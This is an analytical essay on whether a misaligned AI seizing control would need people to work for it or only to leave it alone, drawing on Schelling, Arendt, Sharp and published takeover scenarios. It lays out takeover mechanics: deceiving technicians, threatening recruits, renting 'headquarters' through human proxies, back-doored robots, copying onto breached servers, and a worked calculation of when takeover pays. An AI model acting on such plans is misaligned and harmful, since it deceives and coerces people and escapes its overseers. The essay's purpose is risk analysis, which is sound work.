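# Would a misaligned AI need people to act for it, or only to stay out of its way?

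## What an AI could need from people

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The term covers minor faults, such as a chatbot that flatters people when its makers wanted candour, but researchers concerned about misalignment mostly worry about systems that could pursue a wrong goal for a long time and against resistance. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, cites five studies from 2022 to 2025 as evidence that AI systems already act as if they had goals, and that these can differ from what developers intended. This claim is about what the systems reliably do and does not imply that they are conscious.

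The fear about capable AI systems rests on an argument, made by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others, that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to gather them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) adds that an AI that dominated humanity could pursue its final goal, whatever it was, "without human interference". This outcome is usually called AI takeover, in which an AI or a group of AIs gains lasting control over what happens, against the will of the people who lose it.

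Such an AI may need more than freedom from interference, though. An abandoned power station produces no electricity, even though nobody interferes with it. If a misaligned AI depended on human work to keep its machines going, people would have leverage over it for as long as that dependence lasted, because they could stop working. If it needed only to be left alone, stopping work would give them no leverage, and they would have to prevent a takeover before the AI was secure.

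### A data centre for ten years

Suppose a misaligned AI has gained control of a data centre, a building full of the specialised chips (GPUs) that AI systems run on, and needs the building to keep running for ten years to achieve its goal.

The AI can get some of what it needs by direct seizure, which means taking or holding something itself, without the other side having to do anything. For example, it can change the passwords, lock the owners out of their accounts and copy its software onto every server it can reach.

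It also needs people not to cut the power cable, storm the building or shut the machines down from elsewhere. Non-interference means that people do not stop, disable or retake what the AI controls. They might hold back by choice, out of fear, because they cannot get past the defences, or because they do not know that anything is wrong. In a 2022 essay for his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines AIs that exploit security holes in a company's servers to appear hard at work for the company while using the server farm as their headquarters.

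An AI could also need people to maintain its hardware. Cooling fans fail and transformers burn out. The research group AI Impacts puts the lifetime of a GPU at about five to seven years, so even in an undisturbed data centre, the chips would probably need replacing once within the ten years. People might do this work because the AI pays, persuades or deceives them, with no threat involved, which is called uncompelled cooperation. For example, a technician might receive a work order that she thinks is from her employer, fit the new chips and collect her salary without knowing whom she is cooperating with. People might also do the work because the AI threatens them with something worse if they refuse, which is called compellence.

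It can be hard to tell payment from a threat. *Credible Commitments*, a text on the theory of strategic moves, defines a threat as a pledge to penalize the other side if it goes against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to reward it if it goes along with them. An AI that controlled a town's electricity and offered it only to households that sent a worker could describe the arrangement as a wage. Mohseni distinguishes a party's no-interaction baseline, which is how well off it would be if the other had never existed, from its disagreement point, which is how well off it is if the two fail to agree. The AI's offer is payment if refusing leaves the household as well off as it would have been without the AI. The offer contains a threat if refusing leaves the household worse off than that because the AI has cut the power.

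### Taking, and making someone give

The contrast between direct seizure and compellence comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about military strategy during the Cold War. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he distinguishes "taking what you want", which he calls brute force, from "making someone give it to you", which he calls coercion.

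Brute force only has to overcome the other side's strength, which is why, as Schelling remarks, it works against weeds and floods as well as armies. Coercion depends on what the other side wants and fears. It needs a victim who has something to lose, understands the demand, and believes that complying will avert the harm. Schelling observes that certain death gives a person no choice and therefore no reason to obey. Force achieves something only when someone uses it, whereas the power to hurt works best as a threat that is not carried out.

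The same act can be brute force or coercion, depending on its purpose. Schelling's example is the American campaigns against the Comanches. Hunting them down to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion, though the suffering might have looked much the same in both cases.

His rule that brute force "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration" matters most for an AI. Force can drag a horse to water, but it cannot lead the horse there or make it drink. He also gives an example from unarmed combat. A fighter can disable a man with a blow, but to take him to jail he has to use the man's own efforts. "Come-along" holds do this by threatening pain and giving relief as long as the prisoner complies, so that he walks to jail himself.

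An AI with armed drones could keep a maintenance crew out of the data centre, drive it out or kill it, but none of this would replace a transformer. Schelling makes a similar point in a footnote about the film *A High Wind in Jamaica*, in which a pirate captain holds a knife to the throat of a captive who knows where the money is hidden. The captive says nothing, and the mate laughs because the captive knows he couldn't tell them anything with his throat cut. Likewise, an AI that killed an engineer would lose the skill it needed.

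The rule is less restrictive than it first appears, because the tasks that require collaboration depend on the equipment available. An arresting officer with a stretcher and three colleagues can carry a prisoner who refuses to walk. Similarly, an AI with robots able to replace a transformer would not need an electrician for that job.

Schelling adds that the same attack can coerce one group and only weaken another. The bombing of London in 1940 was coercion against Londoners, because it was meant to terrify them into leaving. For Churchill's government it was a loss of efficiency, since it spoiled transport and made people late for work or afraid to go, but the fear of a few casualties was not going to change the government's decisions. Similarly, an AI that frightened a police unit away from the data centre would coerce the officers, while their government would only have one unit fewer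 with which to retake the building.

### Deterrence and compellence

Schelling distinguishes two kinds of coercion in *The Art of Commitment*, a later chapter of the same book. He uses the familiar word deterrence for a threat meant to stop someone from acting, and compellence for a threat meant to make someone act, which had no settled name in English.

Deterrence involves setting up a threat and waiting. A defender who lays a minefield leaves the next move to the opponent, who may never make it. Compellence usually requires the threatener to start something that stops, or becomes harmless, only when the other side responds. In Schelling's example, a driver who parks across the road deters another driver from passing, since the other driver would have to choose to collide. A driver who wants a parked car out of his way has to drive at it so fast that he can no longer stop in time, while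 leaving the parked driver just enough time to move.

Unlike a deterrent threat, a compellent one needs a deadline, which must give the victim time to comply but not be so distant that compliance becomes unnecessary. Schelling also writes that "Leave me alone" is simple, whereas "Cooperate" is "inexact and open-ended". Both kinds of threat carry an assurance that the victim will be safe if it complies. Under deterrence, each day that people stay away and nothing happens confirms that assurance, but under compellence the victim has to believe in advance that a second demand will not follow the first.

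A threat against interference is therefore deterrence. Suppose the AI announces that it will disable a city's water system if anyone cuts its power. No one has to do anything to comply, the AI's building marks the line that people must not cross, and the threat can stand for ten years without being renewed. Now suppose the AI demands several thousand replacement chips by March. It has to specify which chips, set a date that a factory can meet, check that the chips work, and convince the suppliers that complying will prevent the harm. Schelling notes that when compliance takes time, as with tribute or constructive work, the threatener needs a hostage, a guarantee or a threat that it can resume. An AI that demanded ten years of maintenance would need one of these too.

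The distinction between needing people to act and needing them to stay out of the way is less clear once they have begun to interfere. Schelling observes that a threat meant to end something the opponent is already doing partly resembles compellence, because the opponent must now change course. An AI that warns engineers not to cut the cable is deterring them, but if they have already cut it and the AI threatens them until they reconnect it, the AI needs them to act.

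Deterrence also fails to cover people who merely stop supplying something. In June 1945, French forces under de Gaulle were occupying a province in northern Italy against Allied policy, and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. Instead of attacking, which the French threat covered, Truman notified de Gaulle that the French army would get no more supplies until it withdrew from the Aosta Valley. The army depended entirely on American supplies, so the message worked. Mohseni draws the same distinction between two sources of human leverage over AI, the AI's dependence on what people supply and the costs people can impose on it. Walls, secrecy and deterrent threats can reduce those costs but not the dependence.

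### Takeover, permanent control and extinction

Researchers define loss of control and takeover in different ways. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the literature on "loss of control" and found that some authors mean a loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others mean only situations with no clear path to regaining control. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, counts as takeover only cases in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, excluding power they acquire by trading with people and largely keeping their side of the deals. By that standard, an AI that gained such power by cheating its contractors would have taken over.

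An AI would also need different things from people to gain control than to keep it. To gain control, it has to get past everyone who might stop it, so it mainly needs people not to act, and perhaps help from a few. To keep control for some years, it needs machines to keep working, but people can maintain them. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence, thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and hold robust control while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

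To keep control permanently, an AI would need more: either people who go on working under it indefinitely, or self-sufficiency, because everything wears out eventually, including the factories that make spare parts. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems with enough physical infrastructure, including robots, to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

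AIs that killed everyone would have no human workers left, so if they did it before they were self-sufficient, they would, as Cotra puts it, be taking themselves down too. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a theoretical analysis, similarly concludes that a sufficiently autonomous AI population can keep expanding as humans decline, but one that relies entirely on people to restore it after failures cannot outlast those people.

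Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, found a similar requirement when his team studied how an AI might use nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or greenhouse gases to wipe out humanity. He reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to carry on without people once society began to collapse. It would therefore depend on human help only in the early part of the plan.

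An AI takeover need not lead to human extinction. Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people then alive would die in expectation, and that the chance of literal extinction would be roughly 25%. He describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. One reason he gives for why an AI might kill fewer people is that it may want human allies for a transitional period.

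### Two positions

The argument that a misaligned AI would only need people to stay out of its way starts from the fact that they already run power stations, ports and chip factories, because they want their wages and use the same electricity at home. The AI could live off that activity without giving anyone an order. It would still need somewhere to operate that nobody could shut down, and Karnofsky argues that a relatively modest amount of property would be enough. He assumes an AI with only the abilities of a person working remotely from a computer, and estimates that the computing power used to create it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Those copies could earn money, develop weapons and set up robots to build military equipment, until people were as hesitant to attack their base as they are to attack many small countries today. Early on, the AI might need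 a few people to rent servers or buy land, and it could recruit them through deception, threats or promises. After that, it would need time more than human workers, because as long as nobody stopped it, it could keep building machines to do the remaining human jobs.

The case that an AI needs people to act starts from upkeep. AI Impacts argues that for an AI in anything like the present economy, murdering all humans is suicide. People run the power plants and make replacements for the countless parts of the grid that can break. Cutting-edge GPUs come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key players at each step, scattered across the world, and much of the necessary knowledge is local and exists only in people's heads. An AI cannot seize that knowledge by force, and stopping people from attacking it would not get chips made. The work could also stop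 without anyone resisting, since a war, an epidemic or a currency collapse would empty a factory as thoroughly as a strike. Even an AI that had defeated every attempt to switch it off would have to keep a large part of the human economy fed, paid and at work, and get the right repairs from the right people, until it had machines that could do the same jobs.

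## The argument from theory: when stopping interference is enough

Both positions could be right about the same AI at different times. An AI that depends on electricians this year might own machines that do electricians' work a few years later. Whether it needs people to act, or only to stay out of its way, depends on how long the systems it relies on would run without human work and how long it would take to get machines that can do that work.

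### The argument in steps

The case that non-interference would be enough runs as follows.

1. To reach its goal, a misaligned AI needs certain tasks done, such as generating electricity, cooling its chips and replacing them when they fail.
2. For every one of these essential tasks, machines that the AI controls can do the work now, or the AI can build such machines before the task's buffer time runs out.
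3. Until the AI reaches its goal, nobody who is able to stop, disable or retake its machines does so.
4. The AI can therefore reach its goal without anyone having to work for it.
5. It is easier to get people to leave an AI alone than to get them to work for it.
6. An AI in this position would therefore choose to be left alone, and people could not protect themselves by refusing to work.

Buffer time is how long a system keeps working after human work on it stops. A hospital with a diesel generator and three days of fuel has a three-day buffer against a power cut.

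Let *b* be a task's buffer time, *r* the time the AI needs to get machines that can do the task, and *T* the time it needs to reach its goal, all counted from the day people stop working. The AI can do without people for that task if *r* ≤ *b*, because the machines arrive in time, or if *T* ≤ *b*, because the AI reaches its goal before anything breaks. Non-interference is enough only if every task meets at least one of these conditions. An AI that had automated its power, cooling and security would still depend on people if changing filters met neither condition.

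### An example with invented figures

The AI in the earlier example has gained control of a data centre and needs it to run for ten years. The figures below are invented. Suppose it needs 24 months to get machines that can do every job the data centre requires, including making new chips. Left unattended, the chips last 60 months, the cooling parts 6 months and the power supply 2 weeks.

The machines arrive three years before the chips wear out, but 18 months after the cooling parts fail and almost two years after the power supply fails. People therefore have to maintain the power and cooling until the machines are ready, though they don't have to make new chips.

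Changing the assumptions changes who has to work, and for how long:

| Case | Chips | Cooling parts | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines take 24 months, goal takes ten years | No people | People from month 7 to month 24 | People from week 3 to month 24 |
| The same, but the AI already controls machines that maintain the power supply | No people | People from month 7 to month 24 | No people |
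| Machines take 24 months, goal takes one month | No people | No people | People from week 3 to the end of the month |
| Goal takes one month and the AI already controls the power machines | No people | No people | No people |
| Machines take 72 months, goal takes ten years | People from month 61 to month 72 | People from month 7 to month 72 | People from week 3 to month 72 |

Non-interference is enough only if the AI doesn't need people for any task, which happens when it can achieve its goal quickly and has machines to run its power supply. An AI that wanted to finish one computation or release one weapon might be in that position long before an AI that wanted to last for centuries.

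The tasks also depend on one another. The chips look safe in the 24-month case only because someone keeps the electricity on while the AI builds its machines. If the power fails in the third week, the AI can't finish them. If people staff the factories that make the machines, the AI also needs those people to keep working, or needs machines to replace them first.

An AI could shorten some of these gaps without robots. If the two weeks of power come from a tank of fuel, switching off seven-eighths of the chips might make the fuel last closer to sixteen weeks. That would help an AI whose goal was to stay in existence until some event, but not one that needed a month of computing at full power. Spare cooling parts, by contrast, would help only if something in the building could install them.

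The AI can also influence when people stop working. The 24 months are a problem only if they stop on the first day, and they have no reason to stop if they don't know anything is wrong. If the AI spent 18 months building its machines while technicians came to work as usual, it would have 6 months of building left, which is as long as the cooling parts last. If the technicians kept working for another five and a half months, the power supply would be covered too. Each month of waiting gives someone another chance to discover what the AI is doing, but it also lets the AI use work that people were going to do anyway.

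The number of tasks matters as well as their buffers. Suppose there are ten essential tasks, and the AI has a 90% chance of getting a machine ready in time for each one. If these chances are independent, the AI succeeds at all ten only about 35% of the time. But they might not be independent. A robot with good enough hands and judgement to repair a pump could probably repair a fan too, so one breakthrough in general-purpose robots might cover most of the tasks and bring the overall chance closer to 90%. The AI would therefore probably depend on humans for longer if machines arrive task by task than if one machine can do nearly everything.

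### Everyone, or enough people

There are good reasons to think that inaction is easier to get from people than action. Doing nothing takes no skill, equipment or instructions. Schelling's contrast between deterrence and compellence also supports this, since a threat against interference can stand for years without a deadline.

The difficulty is that a misaligned AI would need everyone who is able to interfere to stay out of its way, but would only need enough people working for it to get the work done.

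Suppose, again with invented figures, that 500 groups could shut down the data centre, including army units, grid operators, the landlord and a few skilled hackers. If each independently has a 1% chance of trying and succeeding over the period that matters, the chance that none of them does is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. The AI would almost certainly lose the data centre, even though each group is 99% likely not to shut it down. Now suppose the AI needs 40 technicians, and 4,000 people have the right skills. If only 2% of them would ever agree to work for it, it would still have about 80 willing technicians, twice as many as it needs.

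An AI with a six-month buffer would suffer no lasting harm from a five-month strike by its cooling technicians, provided that they came back and caught up. But if people stopped leaving it alone for five months, someone could cut a cable on the first afternoon.

The arithmetic depends on the 500 groups deciding independently, and they might not. If none of them knows that the AI has taken control, they all fail to interfere for the same reason. An AI weapon that frightens one general probably frightens the rest. A single cause that holds every group back helps the AI far more than 500 separate causes would. It is also more fragile, because a single discovery can reveal the secret to every group.

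Copies also reduce how much interference an AI has to prevent. If an AI runs in ten data centres and could recover as long as any three remain, one successful raid achieves little, because people would have to seize eight. That might require several countries to coordinate, and each government may prefer that another go first.

In other cases the AI would need nearly everyone who can do the job. If only sixty engineers know how to service a certain machine, and the AI needs fifty of them, eleven refusals stop the work. The concentrated chip supply chain matters to the argument because the pool of people who could keep a chip factory's most specialised equipment running is small, unlike the enormous pool who could clean a ventilation duct.

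Relying on workers also makes it harder for the AI to prevent interference, because any technician it lets into the building could cut a cable, copy a log or tell a journalist. A data centre run by robots could keep people out, but in one that relied on 40 reluctant technicians, the AI would have to check their work for sabotage as well as make sure they turned up.

Whether people act or refrain may also matter less than whether they carry on or change course. Technicians who already service a data centre do not need a reason to continue, but somebody who wants to shut it down has to persuade a superior, find the legal authority and accept the blame if the shutdown was a mistake. Early on, then, an AI could easily get both the work and the non-interference, since both only require people to do what they would have done anyway. It can no longer rely on getting both once people find out what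 they are working for, or once the economy that pays them stops.

### Rulers who depend on obedience

The philosopher Hannah Arendt argued in *On Violence* (1969) that no government has ever ruled by violence alone. She uses "power" for what people have when they act together, and "violence" for the use of implements that multiply the user's strength. She points out that a government's weapons are superior to its people's only as long as soldiers and police are willing to use them. When they stop obeying, the weapons can change hands within hours, as she says happened in the Hungarian revolution. Even a ruler who relies mainly on torture needs secret police and informers. Slaves always outnumbered their masters, and she attributes the masters' control to their solidarity, since they were organised to protect one another.

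She then names one thing that could change this. Robot soldiers would remove the human factor and could allow "one man with a push button" to destroy whomever he pleased. Arendt was borrowing from a writer of the time who predicted that such machines would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". That did not happen, but her point does not depend on the date. If a ruler's soldiers cannot refuse, the ruler no longer needs their support. A misaligned AI in command of such machines would not need even one person to give the orders.

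Robot soldiers could keep people from interfering, but like the armed drones outside the data centre, they would not do the repairs. Arendt's own account of Stalin's rule depends on this difference. She thinks the most compelling explanation for why the regime relaxed its terror after his death is that officials had realised it was leading to the paralysis of the whole country. They did not fear an uprising, against which she considers terror the best safeguard. This is a conjecture about what Soviet officials were thinking, but if it is right, terror kept people from interfering while undermining the work the regime needed from them.

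The political scientist Gene Sharp centred his theory of nonviolent action on rulers' dependence on obedience. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, he argues that rulers do not create their own power. To rule, they must direct other people's behaviour, draw on human and material resources, punish the disobedient and run a bureaucracy, all of which requires the cooperation of officials, specialists and the general population. In his 1980 book *Social Power and Political Freedom*, he concludes that a ruler grows weaker roughly in proportion to the help that people withdraw, if they can keep refusing when the ruler punishes them.

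Sharp illustrates this in *From Dictatorship to Democracy*, a handbook for opponents of dictatorships, with a fourteenth-century Chinese fable. An old man lives on fruit that his monkeys gather for him, and he beats any monkey that fails to hand over its share. One day a young monkey asks the others why they need him. That night they break out of their enclosure, taking the stored fruit, and the old man starves. Even if he had kept them fenced in, he would have starved if they had stopped picking, unless he had a machine to pick the fruit.

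Sharp defines consent so broadly that it includes submission out of terror. Compelled workers consent, in his sense, because they could choose the punishment instead. His theory therefore covers an AI that threatens its workers as well as one that pays them. This breadth also makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any obedience counts as a choice. The theory applies, though, only to a ruler who wants something that requires the population to act.

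The political scientists Lewis Lipsitz and Herbert Kritzer made that objection in 1975, and McGuinness takes it up in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1993), a feminist critique of Sharp. They describe two rulers who don't need the consent of the people they dominate. One wants only land or resources in a thinly populated country, and can drive out or kill the few inhabitants. The other occupies a crowded country but has enough manpower to outnumber its inhabitants. McGuinness adds that both rulers still depend on the cooperation of their own followers. An AI could resemble both rulers. It might want only sites, electricity and minerals, and its manpower might consist of copies of itself and machines. If those machines could do everything that an occupying army and its engineers do, the AI would not need human followers to cooperate.

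### Leverage that needs a joint refusal

Even where an AI depends on workers, their leverage may be smaller than Sharp's theory suggests. He claims that rulers weaken in proportion to the help they lose. This fits taxes well, since a government that collects half as much can spend about half as much, but it fits maintenance badly. In the invented example, the AI needed 40 technicians out of 4,000. If 3,900 of them refused, the other 100 could still do all the work. To stop the work, at least 3,961 would have to refuse. If fewer did, those who refused would lose their wages, or suffer worse, and achieve nothing.

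Workers who depend on a wage, or who are afraid, have a reason to wait until enough others have joined, and if everyone waits, nobody refuses. Trade unions exist partly to solve this problem. Sharp recognises it in *From Dictatorship to Democracy*, which lists the strength of a people's independent organisations, and their ability to withdraw the sources of power collectively, as one of three main factors that decide how far the people can control their government. Without such organisations people are more isolated, and Arendt argues that the effectiveness of terror depends almost entirely on how isolated they are from one another. In her account, informers keep people isolated because anyone might be one. An AI able to read most messages and listen through most phones would not need informers to do this.

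The structure of modern work also makes it hard to withdraw cooperation. In a 1989 review essay on Sharp's theory, Brian Martin objects that dividing the world into rulers and subjects leaves out structures such as capitalism and bureaucracy. The technician who replaces a fan has a contract with a maintenance company, which has a contract with the building's operator, which has a contract with a cloud provider. Nobody in the chain need know that there is an AI at the far end. People cannot withdraw their obedience from a ruler they have never heard of, and if they all stopped maintaining power stations as a precaution, they would also cut off power to their own homes and hospitals.

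The same chains can also carry pressure in the other direction. Johan Galtung, the Norwegian peace researcher, used the phrase "the great chain of nonviolence" for cases where people with no hold over an opponent appeal to others who are closer to it. Most people have no skill that an AI would miss, but they might be neighbours, relatives or customers of the sixty engineers who do, and they could hide those engineers, feed them during a strike or shame them into joining one. Scarce skills help workers because fewer people have to agree and everyone else knows whom to persuade.

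An AI's dependence on people gives them leverage if they know about it, can reach one another, can survive refusing to cooperate for longer than the AI's buffers last, and are hard to replace from outside the group. A strike against a system with a six-month buffer causes no damage for the first six months, and the strikers may run out of money in two.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

Coups have often failed because soldiers would not fire or officials would not carry out the plotters' orders, as in Berlin during the Kapp Putsch of 1920. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this safeguard. A leader who could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to him alone would no longer need to win them over, and a very small group might seize a state that once took thousands of willing people to run.

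*AI-enabled coups* is about human plotters, but the mechanism it describes does not depend on who gives the orders. AI systems that can staff a ministry for a general can also staff it for themselves. One reader went further in a comment, arguing that a person who seized power this way would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take that power. The plotter would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and could not easily use people to control it, since the plan was meant to do without them. A misaligned AI might therefore need only one person with authority to act for it, and that person would think the AI was acting for him.

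The strength of this argument depends on which people the AI replaces. Drafting decrees, monitoring communications, planning operations and answering the public are mostly computer work, so AI systems could take over much of a ministry before robots could do useful work in a substation. Replacing soldiers requires armed machines, but these need less dexterity than a repair crew does. Forethought's argument is therefore stronger for the refusals that have historically stopped seizures of power than for a later refusal to maintain infrastructure. Even a regime with an entirely artificial police force and bureaucracy would lose its electricity if the people who maintained the grid refused to work and nothing could replace them.

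A misaligned AI might also be better able to make upkeep crews work. Soldiers who refuse to fire on strikers protect the strikers' leverage as well as their lives. If machines do the guarding, strikers lose the protection that came from having something in common with the guards. The crews could still refuse to work, but nobody on the other side would be reluctant to punish them.

### Buying what it needs

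Besides being left alone or compelling people to work, a misaligned AI could earn money and spend it on what it wants, including human work. Some writers who worry less than most of the field about a violent takeover think this is the more likely outcome. In their example, someone hires an AI that wants only paperclips. It does the job well and spends its wages on paperclips, so both it and its employer are better off even though their values have almost nothing in common.

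On this view, a capable AI might choose not to take over for several reasons. An attempted takeover can fail, and the more allies it needs, the more likely someone is to expose it. Fighting destroys things that both sides could have used. AIs that live under a system of property and contract benefit from its predictability, and would lose some of that if they took what belonged to people. Newer models would also overtake them, so they would have reason to avoid setting the precedent that the strong may take what the obsolete own. People could therefore live off capital and legal privileges for as long as the system lasted, even if the AIs never shared their values.

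One objection to the trade argument is that powerful agents with different goals have an incentive to take from one another. A defender of the argument replies that, by this reasoning, people would also try to overpower neighbours whose values differ from theirs, and most people never have.

That answer works better for people than for AIs, because people are roughly equal in strength and depend on one another for nearly everything. The trade argument is strongest while AIs need human work, and in the invented example that need lasts two years. An AI might buy electricians' time for those two years, spend some of its profits on machines that do electricians' work, and then have no further reason to pay them. The respect for law that the argument's defenders hope for would then have to rest on something else, such as the AIs' wish for a predictable order among themselves. It is uncertain whether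 that order would include people who had nothing left to sell.

Trade also affects how many people the AI must satisfy. Wages attract the 40 technicians it needs and give landlords, suppliers and tax offices an interest in its survival, so some of the groups able to shut it down would lose money by doing so. The same money may therefore buy the AI both work and non-interference. This could be harmless if the AI kept its bargains and stayed within the law, but an AI that meant to take over could also use it to get through the period when it was most vulnerable.

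### How easy takeover would have to be

Whether an AI would settle for trade depends partly on how good its alternatives are. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has proposed a framework for judging when an AI would rationally attempt a takeover. The AI has to be able to make long plans and stick to them, and it has to consider plans that involve taking over. It has to care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and then be useful. An AI that only wants to fetch a coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a year. Its incentives also have to favour the attempt. These depend on its chance of success, how bad failure would be for it, how much more it would get from a takeover than from the best peaceful option, and how averse it is to what it would have to do along the way.

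Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk, as made by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, relies heavily on the assumption that some AIs will be so capable that they could take over very easily, by many different methods and with a very high probability of success. If that is true, almost any ambition is enough to make takeover attractive, and an AI with a scruple against one method can use another. Otherwise, the details of what the AI wants begin to matter. For example, an AI that strongly disliked deceiving people could not just switch plans if every plan that worked involved deception.

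The assumption can be false if the AI depends on human work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a peaceful career of trading at 60 and a failed takeover at −50. If it maximizes expected value, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above about 73%. If it only needs people to stay out of its way, and has a 90% chance of achieving that, it attempts the takeover. If it must also get people to work for it after they discover what it has done, and has a 70% chance of achieving that, its overall chance falls to 63% and it keeps trading. Once its machines could do the work, the same AI would attempt a takeover without any change in its goals.

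If an AI needed people, more of its own inhibitions would also stand in its way. A self-sufficient AI could lock people out and wait. One that needed technicians would have to deceive them, threaten them or offer them something they would accept from an AI they knew to be hostile. Developers could try to train strong inhibitions against deception and threats, and Carlsmith thinks even fairly imprecise training might be adequate in some cases when the AI has only a few ways to take over. He accepts that an AI with many easy ways to do so could get around such inhibitions.

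One could object that AIs powerful enough to take over easily will eventually arrive, and that these are the ones to worry about. Carlsmith thinks this is at least somewhat complicated, and that the weaker systems before them matter a great deal anyway, because people could use them for alignment research, cybersecurity and other work that would make the later systems safer. The weaker systems are also the most likely to need people to keep the power on.

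## How published takeover scenarios get physical work done

Anyone who writes out an AI takeover step by step must say who or what runs the power stations at each step. Published scenarios therefore show how people who have thought hard about takeover expect an AI to get physical work done, and when they expect it to stop needing people for that work. Few of these writers set out to answer those questions, so readers often have to piece the answers together from passing remarks.

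### Everyone dead in the same second

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he compares losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI to a world in which everybody "suddenly falls over dead within the same second".

That line leaves out what happens to the power stations afterwards. Another entry in the list does deal with the physical work. The AI pays or persuades someone, who doesn't know who the employer is, to do a short laboratory job that produces microscopic machines. These machines copy themselves and do everything from then on. If an AI could design them without years of experiments, it would need one person for a short time. Bacteria already copy themselves, but nobody yet knows how to design something similar that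 builds whatever an engineer asks for.

In reply to the line about sudden death, AI Impacts argued that killing everyone would be suicide for the AI. This argument applies to a world without machines that can do the physical work people do. Killing everyone would not necessarily mean the AI had won, because both sides can lose. AI Impacts then considers four objections.

AI Impacts grants that a superintelligent AI might work out how to run power plants and chip factories by itself. But an AI that relied on this would be risking its whole future on skills it had never tested. Better robots would help less than one might expect, because capable hands are only part of a skill. Very few people can service a chip-making machine, though nearly everyone has the hands for it.

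AI Impacts argues that the AI wouldn't practise first because people would notice. They may find it very hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its goals, but much easier to tell whether it is making semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid. But people could notice the practice and welcome it, which weakens this argument. A company that spent billions on a chip factory without staff would announce it to investors, and engineers who watched an AI learn to run it would think the project was going well. AI Impacts comes close to conceding this when it imagines people asking an AI to prove that it could recreate itself, which it calls an obviously dangerous request.

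The AI might instead enslave the experts, or persuade them so completely that they never refused, until it had learned their skills. AI Impacts thinks this is possible but much harder than persuading a small, hand-picked group, because the AI would need all the relevant people and they live all over the world. For most jobs it would not need all of them, as the example of the 40 technicians showed, but it would need a larger share of the people with the rarest skills. Because there are few of those people, they would also be easier for an AI to identify, watch and threaten.

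The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts replies that the usual argument for why an AI would kill everyone assumes it has long-term goals, which it must survive to pursue. An AI without such goals has less reason to gather power. However, some goals, such as minimising future global warming caused by humans, could be complete once people were dead. AI Impacts accepts that an AI might destroy itself along with its victims, as some human murderers do, but finds this less worrying than an AI that kills to gain power.

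A reader commenting on the post accepts that a power-seeking AI would need the Earth to stay habitable for people for at least some time, and considers the length of that time an interesting question. The reader objects that AI Impacts never tries to solve the problem from the AI's point of view, and so overstates difficulties that have obvious partial remedies.

Participants in another online discussion suggested several such remedies. Solar panels keep producing electricity without people, and a hydroelectric or nuclear plant might run itself for weeks or months. An AI could store energy in advance, or run in a data centre with its own power station. It would also have every computer people left behind, including unused chips, so it might not need to make new ones for a long time. One participant had first claimed that the AI would shut off soon after its victims died, but conceded that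 "soon" could mean months. They still thought that, even with ten thousand robots, the AI would find it hard to last more than a few years and eventually make new chips.

Others disagreed about how much the robots would have to do. One participant expected AI software to be improving so quickly by then that the AI could get far more out of the chips it already had, and would only have to keep them running for weeks or months before it could build whatever it wanted. Another answered that the AI would need enough machines to maintain the chip factories and the plants that supply them with ultra-pure water and silicon. Easy self-copying nanotechnology would remove that problem, but then the argument would depend on it, and anyone making the argument should say so.

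These remedies delay breakdowns or let the AI build replacements faster, but something still has to carry out the repairs. "Suicide" is a fair description of what would happen to an AI with long-term goals and no robots, but it is too strong for one with a few thousand capable robots and warehouses full of spare parts. Nobody in the discussion had measured how long such an AI would last.

### Recruits first, then robots

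Most scenarios give the AI human help at the start and machines later. Karnofsky describes this change in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes). In his main version, companies run huge numbers of human-level AIs because it is profitable. For a long time the AIs mostly behave well, as a population that resents its government may not revolt until it sees a chance of winning. Meanwhile people keep the servers running for ordinary reasons, unaware that anything is wrong.

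The AIs still need property that nobody can shut down, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". They recruit people to rent or buy it, using money that the AIs have shown them how to make. The authorities would find the headquarters hard to recognise because it officially belongs to people. Karnofsky suggests that the AIs might threaten some of these recruits, as well as a few people in key positions, such as political leaders and the heads of companies that run many AIs. Much of the paperwork would need no accomplice, because customers rarely have to appear in person to rent server time, and an AI could sign a contract digitally and wire the money.

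Once the headquarters exists, the AIs there start building factories and robots. Elsewhere, people make robots with hidden back doors that let the AIs take control later. These people may not know whom they are helping. In this account, almost everyone who works for the AIs is paid or deceived, and only a handful act because of threats. The AIs stop needing human workers once their own factories can make enough machines. Karnofsky gives no date for that, and he calls the whole appendix on avoiding shutdown "necessarily speculative".

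He thinks something similar could happen even if people deliberately kept the number of human-level AIs small. A single AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a few allies and start earning money. To an outsider, it might look like a group of people renting computers to run trading strategies.

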